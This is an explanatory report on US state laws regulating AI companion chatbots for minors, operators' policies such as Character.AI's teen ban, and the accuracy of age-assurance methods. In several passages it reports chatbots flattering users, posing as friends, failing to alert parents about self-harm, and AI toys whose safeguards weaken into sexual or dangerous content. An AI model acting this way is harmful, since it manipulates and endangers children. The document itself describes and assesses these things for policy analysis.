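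New York's list of features barred for minors also includes claiming a personal relationship with the user, offering personal opinions, flattery, asking about the user's feelings unprompted, sexually explicit content, promoting self-harm and encouraging the user to keep secrets. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship. A chatbot also may not use personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. California lets a parent turn memory back on, but New York's law has no parental override. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes a statement in which Hochul objected to chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more". Kim and colleagues showed children two chatbots, and the plain one, which reminded the pupil that AI has no feelings, comes much closer to what New York now requires.

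The law applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives ongoing, adaptive replies, so it clearly covers general assistants. Customer service, research and technical bots are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI, told the Associated Press that several of the categories of banned behavior are broad or undefined. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes her question about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, an AI tutor's "good question" to a pupil might count as flattery. California's ban is easier to apply because it covers only excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context.

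New York's 2025 companion law stays in force alongside the new one. It requires a protocol for responding to users of any age who express suicidal thoughts (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*).

Colorado's law regulates characters more lightly. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the law covers publicly available AI systems that primarily simulate human conversation, and requires operators to estimate their users' ages. Once an operator knows that a user is a minor, it may not offer points or rewards to encourage use. It must also take technically feasible measures to prevent sexually explicit output and statements that simulate emotional dependence. The legislature's summary includes no rule against a fictional persona such as Bram, the ship's cook.

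Operators must tell all users that they are talking to AI, and may not present its output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) adds that operators must report to the state every year from 1 July 2027. The contents of the reports depend partly on rules that the attorney general published in draft on 11 August 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

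The size of Colorado's penalty is less certain. *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), a press release from Healthier Colorado, which welcomed the law, puts it at $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection act. An earlier version of the bill, which Colorado Legislative Council Staff analysed in May, set it at $5,000.

| | California, SB 1119 | New York, S 9051-B | Colorado, HB 26-1263 |
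|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 28 October 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| Services covered | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies | Public AI services that primarily simulate human conversation |
| Main rules for minors | Limits on time, memory and notifications; measures against 14 behaviours; risk assessments and audits | Ban on 12 features, including posing as a human character | No rewards for use; measures against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence |
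| Who enforces it | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Attorney general | Mainly the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 (negligent) or $15,000 (intentional) per affected child, per violation | $25,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation, according to Healthier Colorado |
| Start | Age checks 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027; first audits by 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

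New York's attorney general can also ask a court to make an operator hand over its profits from a violation, and to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Losing its model could hurt a company more than the fine if the model is its main asset.

### Federal law and other countries

ABC News reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI when New York's law passed, and that President Trump had warned the states not to regulate it either. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order told the officials drafting a national framework not to propose overriding state laws on child safety.

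The federal bill aimed most directly at characters is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would go further than any of the three state laws by banning AI companions for minors and requiring operators to verify every user's age.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. Such orders are used to gather information and are not accusations of breaking the law. State attorneys general have also sued under older consumer protection laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

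Other countries have relied partly on broader laws. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, said in November 2024 that the Act applies where users can share chatbots they have made. It therefore covers open catalogues but may not cover an app with a single companion. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

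The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. It also requires that people know when they are talking to AI, but it doesn't limit AI companionship itself.

Australia and China have written rules that specifically address AI companions. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to keep under-18s away from sexual and self-harm content, using age checks where the risk is high. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The draft required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an AI for emotional companionship, and a reminder for anyone who had chatted for two hours without a break.

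### Objections to the state laws

One objection to strict rules is that they amount to a ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) treats AB 1064, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, as a companion to SB 243. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, Newsom called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but argued that the state could not prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". He promised to work on another bill, and SB 1119 became law the next year. It permits companion chatbots for children under conditions that are costly to meet, and an operator can avoid nearly all of them by excluding minors. Some operators will probably do so, and children would then lose access to those chatbots, which is part of what Newsom said he wanted to avoid.

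The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter about the March version of SB 1119, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it but also called it "an important step in the right direction". The state senate gave the amended bill final approval by 39 votes to none.

The Business Council of New York State objected more strongly to an earlier version of New York's bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It argued that pupils from poorer families, who use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose most if companies withdrew their tools. The law bans certain features but not tutoring, so a company could still offer a tutor without those features. But a tutor that remembers that a pupil panics in exams may count as using a personal matter from an earlier session, and a cautious company might remove memory altogether.

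The Council also called the bill contradictory because it defined a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, yet required age checks on everyone before the operator could offer the banned features. The final law keeps both provisions. They can work together if operators learn users' ages from the checks, but adults will still have to prove their age to use an ordinary character.

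The chatbot laws both restrict and compel speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to do either. The closest court cases concern other services. On 13 November 2026 NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York over a law that requires warning labels on social media. Foster (2026), writing for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York*, argues that the state is forcing websites to deliver the state's message. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

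The duty to tell users that a character is AI looks safer from a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that the government can more easily require businesses to state uncontroversial facts about what they sell. California's notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to a warning label and easier to challenge.

Recent rulings on age checks have favored the states. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. A year later a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors' use of social media. In Techdirt's *Netchoice stories*, Mike Masnick criticizes the Ohio decision as a moral panic and sees it as extending the Texas reasoning to lawful speech. Such an extension would also help states defend chatbot laws, though most conversations with a character are much more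 like reading a story than like pornography.

NetChoice is also suing to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). New York's chatbot law borrows its age-check methods from that act, but a win for NetChoice would not necessarily stop the checks, because the chatbot law has a fallback standard for any period when the borrowed rules are not in effect.

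Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and the bans on what a character may say depend on the answer. Character.AI raised the free-speech defence in Megan Garcia's case. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold at that early stage that the characters' output was speech, though she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before a higher court could consider the question. If courts do treat the output as speech, New York's ban on fictional humans will be hard to defend, because it forbids harmless stories along with harmful ones. California's ban on encouraging a child to self-harm would be much easier to defend.

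Operators also complain about the cost of following different rules in each state, and more states may soon add their own. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by a consumer group that promotes its own model bill, lists proposals of varying strictness, including an Arizona bill that passed both chambers but was vetoed. Gluck expects that other states may copy California or New York in 2027.

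Age checks should add little to this cost, since Eichen and Leong expect mostly the same methods to satisfy California and Colorado. The rules on design and conversation are harder to reconcile, because no state's law is the strictest on every point. New York sets no time limits, and California doesn't ban fictional characters outright. An operator that wanted one version for minors everywhere would have to combine California's time limits, New York's ban on human personas and Colorado's ban on rewards, and would end up with something closer to a plain assistant than a character. Otherwise, it could run a different version in each state, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one, or stop serving minors.

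## Deciding whether minors may chat with characters

An operator can exclude minors from open-ended chat, give them a restricted version, admit them with a parent's permission, or apply child protections to everyone. Excluding minors is the cheapest way to comply with the new state laws. But the four policies prevent different problems and can fail in different ways.

| Policy | What it protects against | What it costs | What it depends on |
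|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude minors from open-ended chat | Nearly all harm from conversations on that service | Teenagers lose harmless uses too; the operator loses users | Telling minors from adults |
| Restricted version | Sexual, violent and self-harm content | A second version to build and test; blander characters | Filters that hold, and knowing who is a minor |
| Parent's permission | Use that an informed parent would refuse | Less privacy for teenagers; no access for those whose parents never respond | Parents who understand the controls and use them |
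| Child protections for everyone | The same harms as a restricted version, including for minors who pose as adults | Adults lose content and time they may lawfully have | Filters that hold, and adults who accept the limits |

### A restricted version for teenagers

Character.AI first tried a restricted version, introducing a separate model for under-18s in December 2024, two months after Megan Garcia sued. CNN (2025) reports that the company wanted this model to produce less sensitive or suggestive content, and that it later offered parents a weekly email about their teenager's activity. The company also narrowed the choice of characters, limited romantic conversations and notified teenagers of the time they had spent.

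In principle this keeps what is good about characters, since Ines could still tell Bram, the invented ship's cook, about her maths test. Character.AI's version failed in two ways. The company was not checking birth dates in July 2025, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult model. The teenagers' model also let through a lot of harmful content, as the ParentsTogether test showed.

OpenAI made the same choice for ChatGPT in August 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reports that OpenAI tries to enrol all young users automatically, so the restrictions reach some who would never have asked for them. Common Sense Media tested the teen mode and judged it an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*,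 reports that most of the safeguards failed. The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and did not alert parents when users discussed self-harm or suicide. The product was less than two months old, and OpenAI may fix much of this. But OpenAI has far more money and staff than any character service, so a smaller operator shouldn't expect its own version for teenagers to work at the first attempt.

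### A parent's permission

In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see what topics their children discussed, though not the full conversations (Fortune, 2025). Under this plan teenagers would have had access unless a parent objected. A stricter approach, like the one in China's draft rules, requires a guardian's consent before a child can chat.

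In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to blanket bans, which cut children off from useful tools. Common Sense Media, however, argues that such controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If that is right, whether children can chat with characters depends mostly on the default setting. Most children will have access without a parent's decision if it is on by default, while many will be kept out if it is off, because a parent never opened the email about it.

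Parental permission means most when the parent is present during the chat. Karandeep Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, told TIME that his six-year-old daughter loved making up stories with characters. She was too young for the service, so she used his account while he supervised. Few parents will supervise a 15-year-old that closely, and most teenagers that age wouldn't accept it.

When parents buy an AI toy, they give their child permission to chat with it. The American Prospect (2026) describes a test by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, of four AI toys sold for children aged 3 to 12. Most had some safeguards, but these began to weaken in conversations of about ten minutes or more, and the toys would then discuss sexual topics or where to find dangerous household items. A parent who tried the toy for only five minutes would not have noticed the problem. Although the toys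 were sold for young children, they ran on popular models designed for general use.

### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI abandoned restricted chat for teenagers after less than a year. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for two hours a day at first, then less over the following weeks. The company would estimate users' ages with a new system, and adults mistaken for minors could prove their age. The closure began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*.

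One reason Character.AI gave for banning minors from character chats was that regulators had asked about the content teenagers might encounter. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, adds that the company hoped to set a precedent for the industry. But The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports that the company also apologised to its teenage users and said that most of them chatted "within the bounds of our content rules". If so, bad content cannot be the whole case for a ban, because better filters would have dealt with the chats that broke the rules.

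Doubts remain about open-ended chat even when its content is clean. Anand told TIME that the long-term impact of talking to chatbots "could be unhealthy, or is not fully understood". He pointed to research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Anand seemed to regard this as a provisional precaution rather than a finding, and expected to bring typed conversations back once the technology allowed safer ones.

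He also denied that the lawsuits affected the timing. That is hard to fully believe, given that the company agreed to settle five of them six weeks after the ban took effect. But the company's other reasons to act don't weaken its argument about long-term effects.

Character.AI offered teenagers Stories, a form of guided fiction, in place of chat. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* explains that the user picks two or three characters and a genre, then either writes a premise or has the service generate one. The AI tells the story and stops often for the user to choose what happens next. Ines could put Bram in a shipwreck and decide whether he takes the lifeboat, but she couldn't chat with him about her maths test.

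Stories therefore removes the long exchange in which a chat can drift into romance or despair. But it is less controlled than a story with a few fixed branches. The user can write the premise and the AI writes the rest, so nobody can check every path beforehand. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that minors could use Stories to set up scenes of explicit relationships and violence.

### What happened after the ban

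There is little public evidence on how many minors stopped chatting. DemandSage, citing the analytics firm Similarweb, lists 185.5 million visits to Character.AI's website in October 2025, 181.2 million in November and 194.4 million in January 2026. These totals show no clear effect from the ban, but they are weak evidence of whether minors stopped chatting. Anand had put self-declared minors at under 10% of users, so growth among adults could have hidden their departure, and some teenagers were presumably still visiting for Stories.

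The account data from the bankruptcy are just as hard to interpret. Almost a year after the ban, minors still held about a tenth of the American accounts, but many of those may have been idle. The pending sale excludes minors' accounts, so teenagers who stayed for Stories may lose it too.

Kentucky alleged in January 2026 that the ban covered only users who admitted they were under 18, and that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. Anand had conceded before the ban that someone can always get around an age check, and said he wanted better accuracy rather than perfection.

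Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by Character.AI's own account, its business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. The company's filings therefore do not support the conclusion that banning minors from chat would be ruinous for other operators.

### Meta's pause

Meta went from a permissive policy to excluding minors within months. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told Fortune that the examples Reuters reported were inaccurate and that it had removed them. Its plan for parental controls followed in October.

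On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would stop teenagers from using its characters until a new version was ready. The pause applied worldwide and across all of Meta's apps (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reports that it covered people with teen accounts and people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age prediction flagged as suspected teenagers.

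A spokesperson told The Verge that Meta was rebuilding its characters for users of all ages and didn't want to build the parental controls twice. That is plausible, although Fortune (2026) points out that a trial was days away in New Mexico over claims that Meta's platform had put children at risk of sexual exploitation. The new characters for teenagers would have parental controls and keep to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies. As of January 2026, Meta's exclusion of teenagers was meant to be temporary, but the company had given no date for the new characters.

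The pause left Meta AI, the company's general assistant, available to teenagers, with protections that Meta describes as age-appropriate. The October plan also did not let parents turn the assistant off. Many teenagers use general assistants as companions, so some may have moved their conversations from Meta's characters to the assistant in the same app.

### Do excluded teenagers go somewhere worse?

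Operators most readily object that restrictions push minors to less safe platforms, and the main evidence for this comes from an operator, Character.AI. Anand told The Verge that the company's under-18 user base shrank after it tightened the restrictions in 2025 "because those users went into other platforms, which are not as safe". BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* repeats his remark to TechCrunch that the company had lost much of that user base.

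Anand could see accounts become inactive, but it is not obvious how he could know where their owners went or whether some had returned as self-declared adults. He also had an interest in presenting his service as the safer one. The Pew Research Center could test this better by asking teenagers again which chatbots they use, as it did just before the ban.

Anand was describing the effect of restrictions, before there was any ban. The objection therefore applies to any safeguard that teenagers notice and dislike, and an operator who fully accepted it could never tighten such safeguards.

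Displacement also has to be large before it cancels a ban's benefit. Suppose a ban shuts out 100 teenagers, and 40 move to a service twice as risky while the rest stop using characters. The total risk falls by a fifth. If 60 move instead, it rises by a fifth. Nobody knows the share who move or the difference in risk, and both probably vary by country and age. The outcome is likely to be worst for the heaviest users, who have the strongest reason to look for a replacement.

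People who favour a ban usually reply that it should cover every operator. Anand welcomed Senator Hawley's bill to keep minors off AI companions nationwide, and told TIME it would be sad if users left for "other platforms that are not taking this responsibility". A national ban would keep minors off the best-known alternatives, but not off foreign services that ignore American law.

Another reply is that the service teenagers are leaving was not safe either. Common Sense Media argues that adolescents experiment, test boundaries and act on impulse, and its testers found no experience on Character.AI that was purely beneficial. This supports a ban on Character.AI as it was in 2025, but it would be a weaker argument against a restricted service that passed Common Sense Media's tests, if one can be built.

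### Losing something they valued

Futurism's *Big Changes* found concern, sadness and anger about the ban in comments from many self-described minors. Some had surprising ideas about who was to blame. One blamed other teenagers, saying they should have "just interacted with AI normally". These comments come from people who cared enough to post, and their ages are unconfirmed.

Teenagers who wrote fiction with characters have lost a hobby. They can still create characters, reread old chats, make videos and write stories alone. But Anand admitted that users spent a much smaller share of their time on features other than chat, which suggests that most came for the chat. He said this before Stories launched, and teenagers may have liked that feature more. Supporters of a ban can fairly say that a child's safety matters more than a hobby. Still, if most teenagers kept to the rules, most of those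 who lost the hobby had been in no obvious danger.

Some people who support the ban worry about how abrupt it was. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called it a "good first step", but said the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect emotionally dependent young users psychologically. Users had less than four weeks' notice. The two-hour limit was meant to ease them out, but according to TIME the average user spent only 70 to 80 minutes a day on the service, so most would not have been affected until the limit had been reduced considerably.

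The comments after the ban show distress, but not how long it lasted or whether it harmed anyone. If some teenagers do depend on a character, that is a reason to give more notice, reduce access more slowly and offer human help, but a poor reason to leave the chat open indefinitely. A new service that never admits minors avoids this problem if its age checks work.

### Protections for everyone

Jain also complained that an age limit leaves the product unchanged. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes her as saying that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", even though adults are also susceptible to manipulation.

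Giving everyone the children's version would answer her, and it would also protect minors who pass as adults. Few operators will do it in full, since a 40-year-old who wants to write a romance with a character would have to go elsewhere. But hardly anyone of any age is worse off if a character never insists that it is human, never encourages self-harm and never begs the user to stay. An operator could apply those rules to every account and use age checks only for sexual content and time limits, where restrictions would affect adults more. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult would still have the most important protections.

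## Establishing how old a user is

An operator that treats minors differently from adults has to work out which users are minors. It can ask for a birth date, infer age from behaviour, estimate it from a face, check an identity document, or accept an age signal or cryptographic proof of age from the user's device. The methods that anyone can use tend to make the most mistakes, while the more reliable ones require sensitive data or exclude some people. Large operators therefore combine several methods.

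### Declared birth dates

Most services start by asking new users for their date of birth. Anyone can answer this question, and it gives the operator no other personal information, but a child who wants to chat has an obvious reason to lie. Common Sense Media's testers got past such questions easily, which shows that a child could too, but there seems to be no reliable figure for how many children lie about their age.

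A declared date of birth is more useful when it would restrict the user's access. On a service that limits what minors can do, an adult has little reason to claim to be 14, so the operator can generally believe a user who does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform California Children's Social Media Protections Rulemaking Process* cautions against relying on declared age alone but says it can be useful alongside other methods.

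### Inferring age from behaviour

An operator can train a classifier, a program that sorts accounts into groups, on accounts whose owners' ages are already known. The classifier then scores every other account on how likely it is to belong to a minor. According to The Verge, Character.AI's model uses the types of characters a person chooses, other activity on the site and data from third parties. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists its signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation.

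If, at four o'clock on a school day, Ines tells Bram, the invented ship's cook, about a maths test, a classifier could reasonably flag her as a likely schoolgirl. But a maths teacher who chats with Bram to unwind after work might look much the same. People close to 18 are probably the hardest to classify, since a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class lead similar lives.

Age inference requires no extra steps from users, but the operator has to analyse everyone's activity, including adults'. Inference also relies on some past activity. A new account has almost none, so a child may chat for a while before the classifier flags them.

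Neither company seems to have published an error rate. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults ended up in ChatGPT's teen mode and worried that getting out would compromise their privacy. Complaints are a poor guide to accuracy, though, because teenagers mistaken for adults don't complain.

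### Estimating age from a face

In facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie, and a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates how old the user is. Unlike face recognition, this doesn't require identifying the user, so the provider can delete the picture immediately. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part D* (2025), which reports on a test funded by the Australian government, found that most providers deleted the image immediately or kept it on the user's device. The method suits people without identity documents, but not those who have no camera or don't want to photograph their face.

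The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continuously tests algorithms that estimate age from photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST runs them on millions of photographs from government files. One measure, Challenge-25, follows a rule that some shops apply to alcohol. A person passes if the algorithm estimates her age at 25 or older, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way. The table gives results for five of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 edition, tested on photographs from immigration offices.

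| Algorithm | 17-year-olds who passed as 25 or over | Boys 14–17 who passed | Girls 14–17 who passed | Adults 18–71 who needed another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (newer version) | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 14.0% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Yoti (newest version) | 6.7% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| Jumio | 11.5% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 34.1% | 36.1% | 4.8% |

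The median algorithm passed about 8% of 17-year-olds. Younger teenagers passed less often, which is the main reason the columns for ages 14 to 17 are lower. One algorithm passed about 27 times as many 17-year-olds as another, so an operator's choice of supplier could matter more than almost anything else it does about age.

Girls passed as 25 or over more often than boys with 30 of the 33 algorithms, and about seven times as often with Yoti's. NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and doesn't measure skin tone. The gaps between regions can be large. The newer algorithm from Innovatrics passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, compared with 2% of girls that age born in Eastern Europe and 2% of boys that age born in East Africa. Averages by sex or by region alone would therefore hide that East African girls had the worst protection.

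Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest Challenge-25 error rate in NIST's May 2026 update was 1.7%, but doesn't say which ages that figure covers. If it is for 17-year-olds, the best result has barely changed since 2025, although the article reports that the newest algorithms have smaller average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups.

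Age estimates may be less accurate for selfies taken in a bedroom than for the standardised photographs taken in immigration offices, since NIST found higher error rates with poorer images. It didn't test the effect of disguises or make-up. Some people also look older than they are to almost any algorithm. NIST tested algorithms on 1,991 dated self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, and even the most accurate one was wrong by about three years on average. A 16-year-old who looks three years older to an algorithm might repeatedly pass as an adult, even with different photographs.

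The best systems in the Australian trial had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but results near an age limit were poor. When six providers checked whether people were at least 16, they wrongly accepted 73% of the 15-year-olds. The trial left two other providers out of that calculation because they performed so badly. The six also rejected 13.9% of the 16-year-olds, according to the trial's table, though its text gives 8.5%. California will let 16- and 17-year-olds, but not younger children, return to old conversations, and a selfie is a weak basis for telling those groups apart.

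The trial found an average error of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. It considered this difference acceptable under a rule of thumb from American employment regulation, which tolerates a gap of up to 20% between groups. The Guardian analysed the trial's data and disputed that conclusion. It found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

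The average error is also the wrong measure for judging age checks. It combines guesses that are too high with guesses that are too low, while a child-safety check fails only when it classifies a minor as an adult. Hanaoka and colleagues reject the measure for that reason. The trial's review of providers found more false positives among people with darker skin and weaker accuracy for women near age limits. It tested too few First Nations people to draw a firm conclusion about them.

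### Why operators set a buffer

If an operator accepted everyone whose estimated age was 18, many 17-year-olds would get in, because estimates are normally off by a year or two. A buffer reduces this problem by requiring an estimate well above the legal age. In the Australian trial's example, an adults-only service accepts people who appear to be 21 or over, rejects those who appear to be under 15 and asks everyone in between for other proof.

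The trial concluded that few minors get past an 18 limit if the operator requires an estimated age of about 21 or 22. NIST's figures are less reassuring. With the cut-off at 22, Idemia's newer algorithm passed 1.5% of minors and Yoti's newest passed 4.8%. These averages give more weight to older teenagers. With the cut-off at 28, the rates fell to 0.1% and 0.4%.

A higher cut-off also means that more adults face another check. With Idemia's algorithm, the share of adults who would need one rose from 8.5% at a cut-off of 22 to 19.4% at 28. Those figures assume that users are spread evenly between 18 and 71, which is unlikely on a character service. The algorithm estimated that only 10% of 20-year-olds were 25 or over, so with a cut-off of 25, a service whose adult users were mostly students would have to ask nearly all of them for more than a selfie.

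### Identity documents

An official document gives an exact birth date, so it can distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old even when their faces don't show the difference. OpenAI and Character.AI both use Persona, a company that checks ages and identities. For ChatGPT, Persona reads the birth date from a photograph of the document and compares the document's portrait with a new selfie. This makes it harder for a child to use a parent's licence, although a child could still pass with a convincing forgery or a similar-looking sibling's document.

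An identity document raises more privacy concerns than a selfie alone because it carries a legal name and often an address, and people tell characters things they would not want connected with their name. OpenAI says it never receives the document, only the birth date or an age prediction, and that Persona deletes uploads within seven days.

Keeping age-check data only briefly limits what a thief can take, but thieves can still steal documents that operators or their contractors keep for appeals. In October 2025 Discord said that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to challenge decisions about their age.

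Some adults can't use document checks. According to the Australian trial, First Nations people, recent migrants and younger people are less likely to hold official documents. An 18-year-old without a passport or driving licence could fail the selfie check because she looks young, and then have no document to prove her age.

### Proof that reveals only an age threshold

Cryptography can confirm that someone is at least 18 without disclosing her name, birth date or anything else about her. The issuing authority electronically signs a digital credential, such as a driving licence, which the user stores on her phone. When a service asks whether she is an adult, the phone computes a proof that it holds a signed credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago. The service checks the proof using the authority's public key, a published number used to verify its signatures.

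Forging such a proof is practically impossible if the system works as designed, so the remaining errors come from people. A child could borrow an unlocked phone, or the authority could issue a credential to the wrong person. Users give up little privacy, but they need a suitable document and phone. A facial estimate can't replace the document, because the Australian trial found such estimates too uncertain to support a reusable credential.

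### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, also known as AB 1043, moves the age question from the app to the device. From 1 January 2027, a device's operating system must ask for its user's age or birth date. *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, adds that people who already have a device must enter this information too. The system then sends apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The California Legislature's *AB 1043* requires developers to request the age range when a user downloads and launches their app, and bars the operating system from sending more information than the Act requires.

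The Act treats a developer that receives the signal as actually knowing the user's age range. If a 14-year-old's phone had sent the range 13 to 15, Character.AI could not tell a court that it didn't know she was that young. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that the Act itself doesn't specify what the developer must then do. Other laws, such as Adam's Law, impose duties based on that knowledge.

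A developer also has to accept the signal unless it has "clear and convincing evidence" that the age range is wrong, according to Goodwin's *California's Year-End Privacy Wave* (2025). This could be awkward for an operator whose classifier suggests that a user is a child when the signal puts them at 18 or over. A score indicating that an account is slightly more likely than not to belong to a minor would probably not meet that standard, but a user's repeated remarks about her eighth-grade teachers might.

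The signal is cheap, reveals little about users and spares them a separate check in every app, but its accuracy depends on the age entered during set-up. CalMatters' *AB 1856* (2026), which covers a September 2026 amendment, explains that the account holder enters the age of the device's user. When the user is a young child, the account holder will often be a parent, who has less reason to lie than the child. A teenager who sets up her own phone may claim to be an adult, and every app will then receive the same false answer. Texas wrote a stricter law that calls for a "commercially reasonable method of verification" instead.

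### The standard for web browsers

The signal covers apps, but people can also reach many character services through a browser. When they do, Adam's Law relies on a standard from California's 2024 social media law, under which the operator must have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor. The California Attorney General must issue rules explaining that standard by 1 January 2027. Eichen and Leong report that the May 2026 draft accepts facial analysis, government documents and cryptographic proof, and expressly rejects self-declaration.

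An app could therefore accept a typed birth date that would not be enough on a website. If Ines had entered a false date when setting up her phone, Character.AI's app would receive an adult signal and generally have to accept it. If she typed the same date into Character.AI's website, the operator would still need better evidence. The difference seems hard to justify by the risk, since the conversations are the same, but it spares app developers from checking everyone's face or documents.

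According to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026), the draft also rejects payment methods that minors can use and would require operators to counter new ways of evading checks, including those that AI makes possible. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that operators could not require a government document or make it the only method. They would also have to publish a report with the data and reasoning behind their age checks. If that duty applies to character services, the public may see some of the accuracy figures that Character.AI and OpenAI have not released.

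### From inference to appeal

Persona's *Verifying Age* recommends starting with methods that cause users little trouble and asking for a document only when necessary. The Australian trial also supports asking for stronger proof when an estimate is uncertain. This spares most adults from handing over a document and gives people whom one method misjudges another chance.

PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) explains that Character.AI first analyses account data and asks nothing more of people it judges to be adults. A user flagged as a possible minor can dispute the result with a selfie, and Persona asks for a document only if the selfie check fails. PiunikaWeb (2025), in an article on the original announcement, reports that the first step also uses login information and that Character.AI, like OpenAI, promises never to see the documents, which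 Persona deletes after a week.

OpenAI moves an account into ChatGPT's teen mode when it predicts that the user may be under 18, even if she declared an adult birth date. She gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. The verification service Persona asks for a selfie, a document or both, depending on the country. Once she has verified her age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Predictions can change over time, so an adult may have to prove her age after months of using ChatGPT without trouble.

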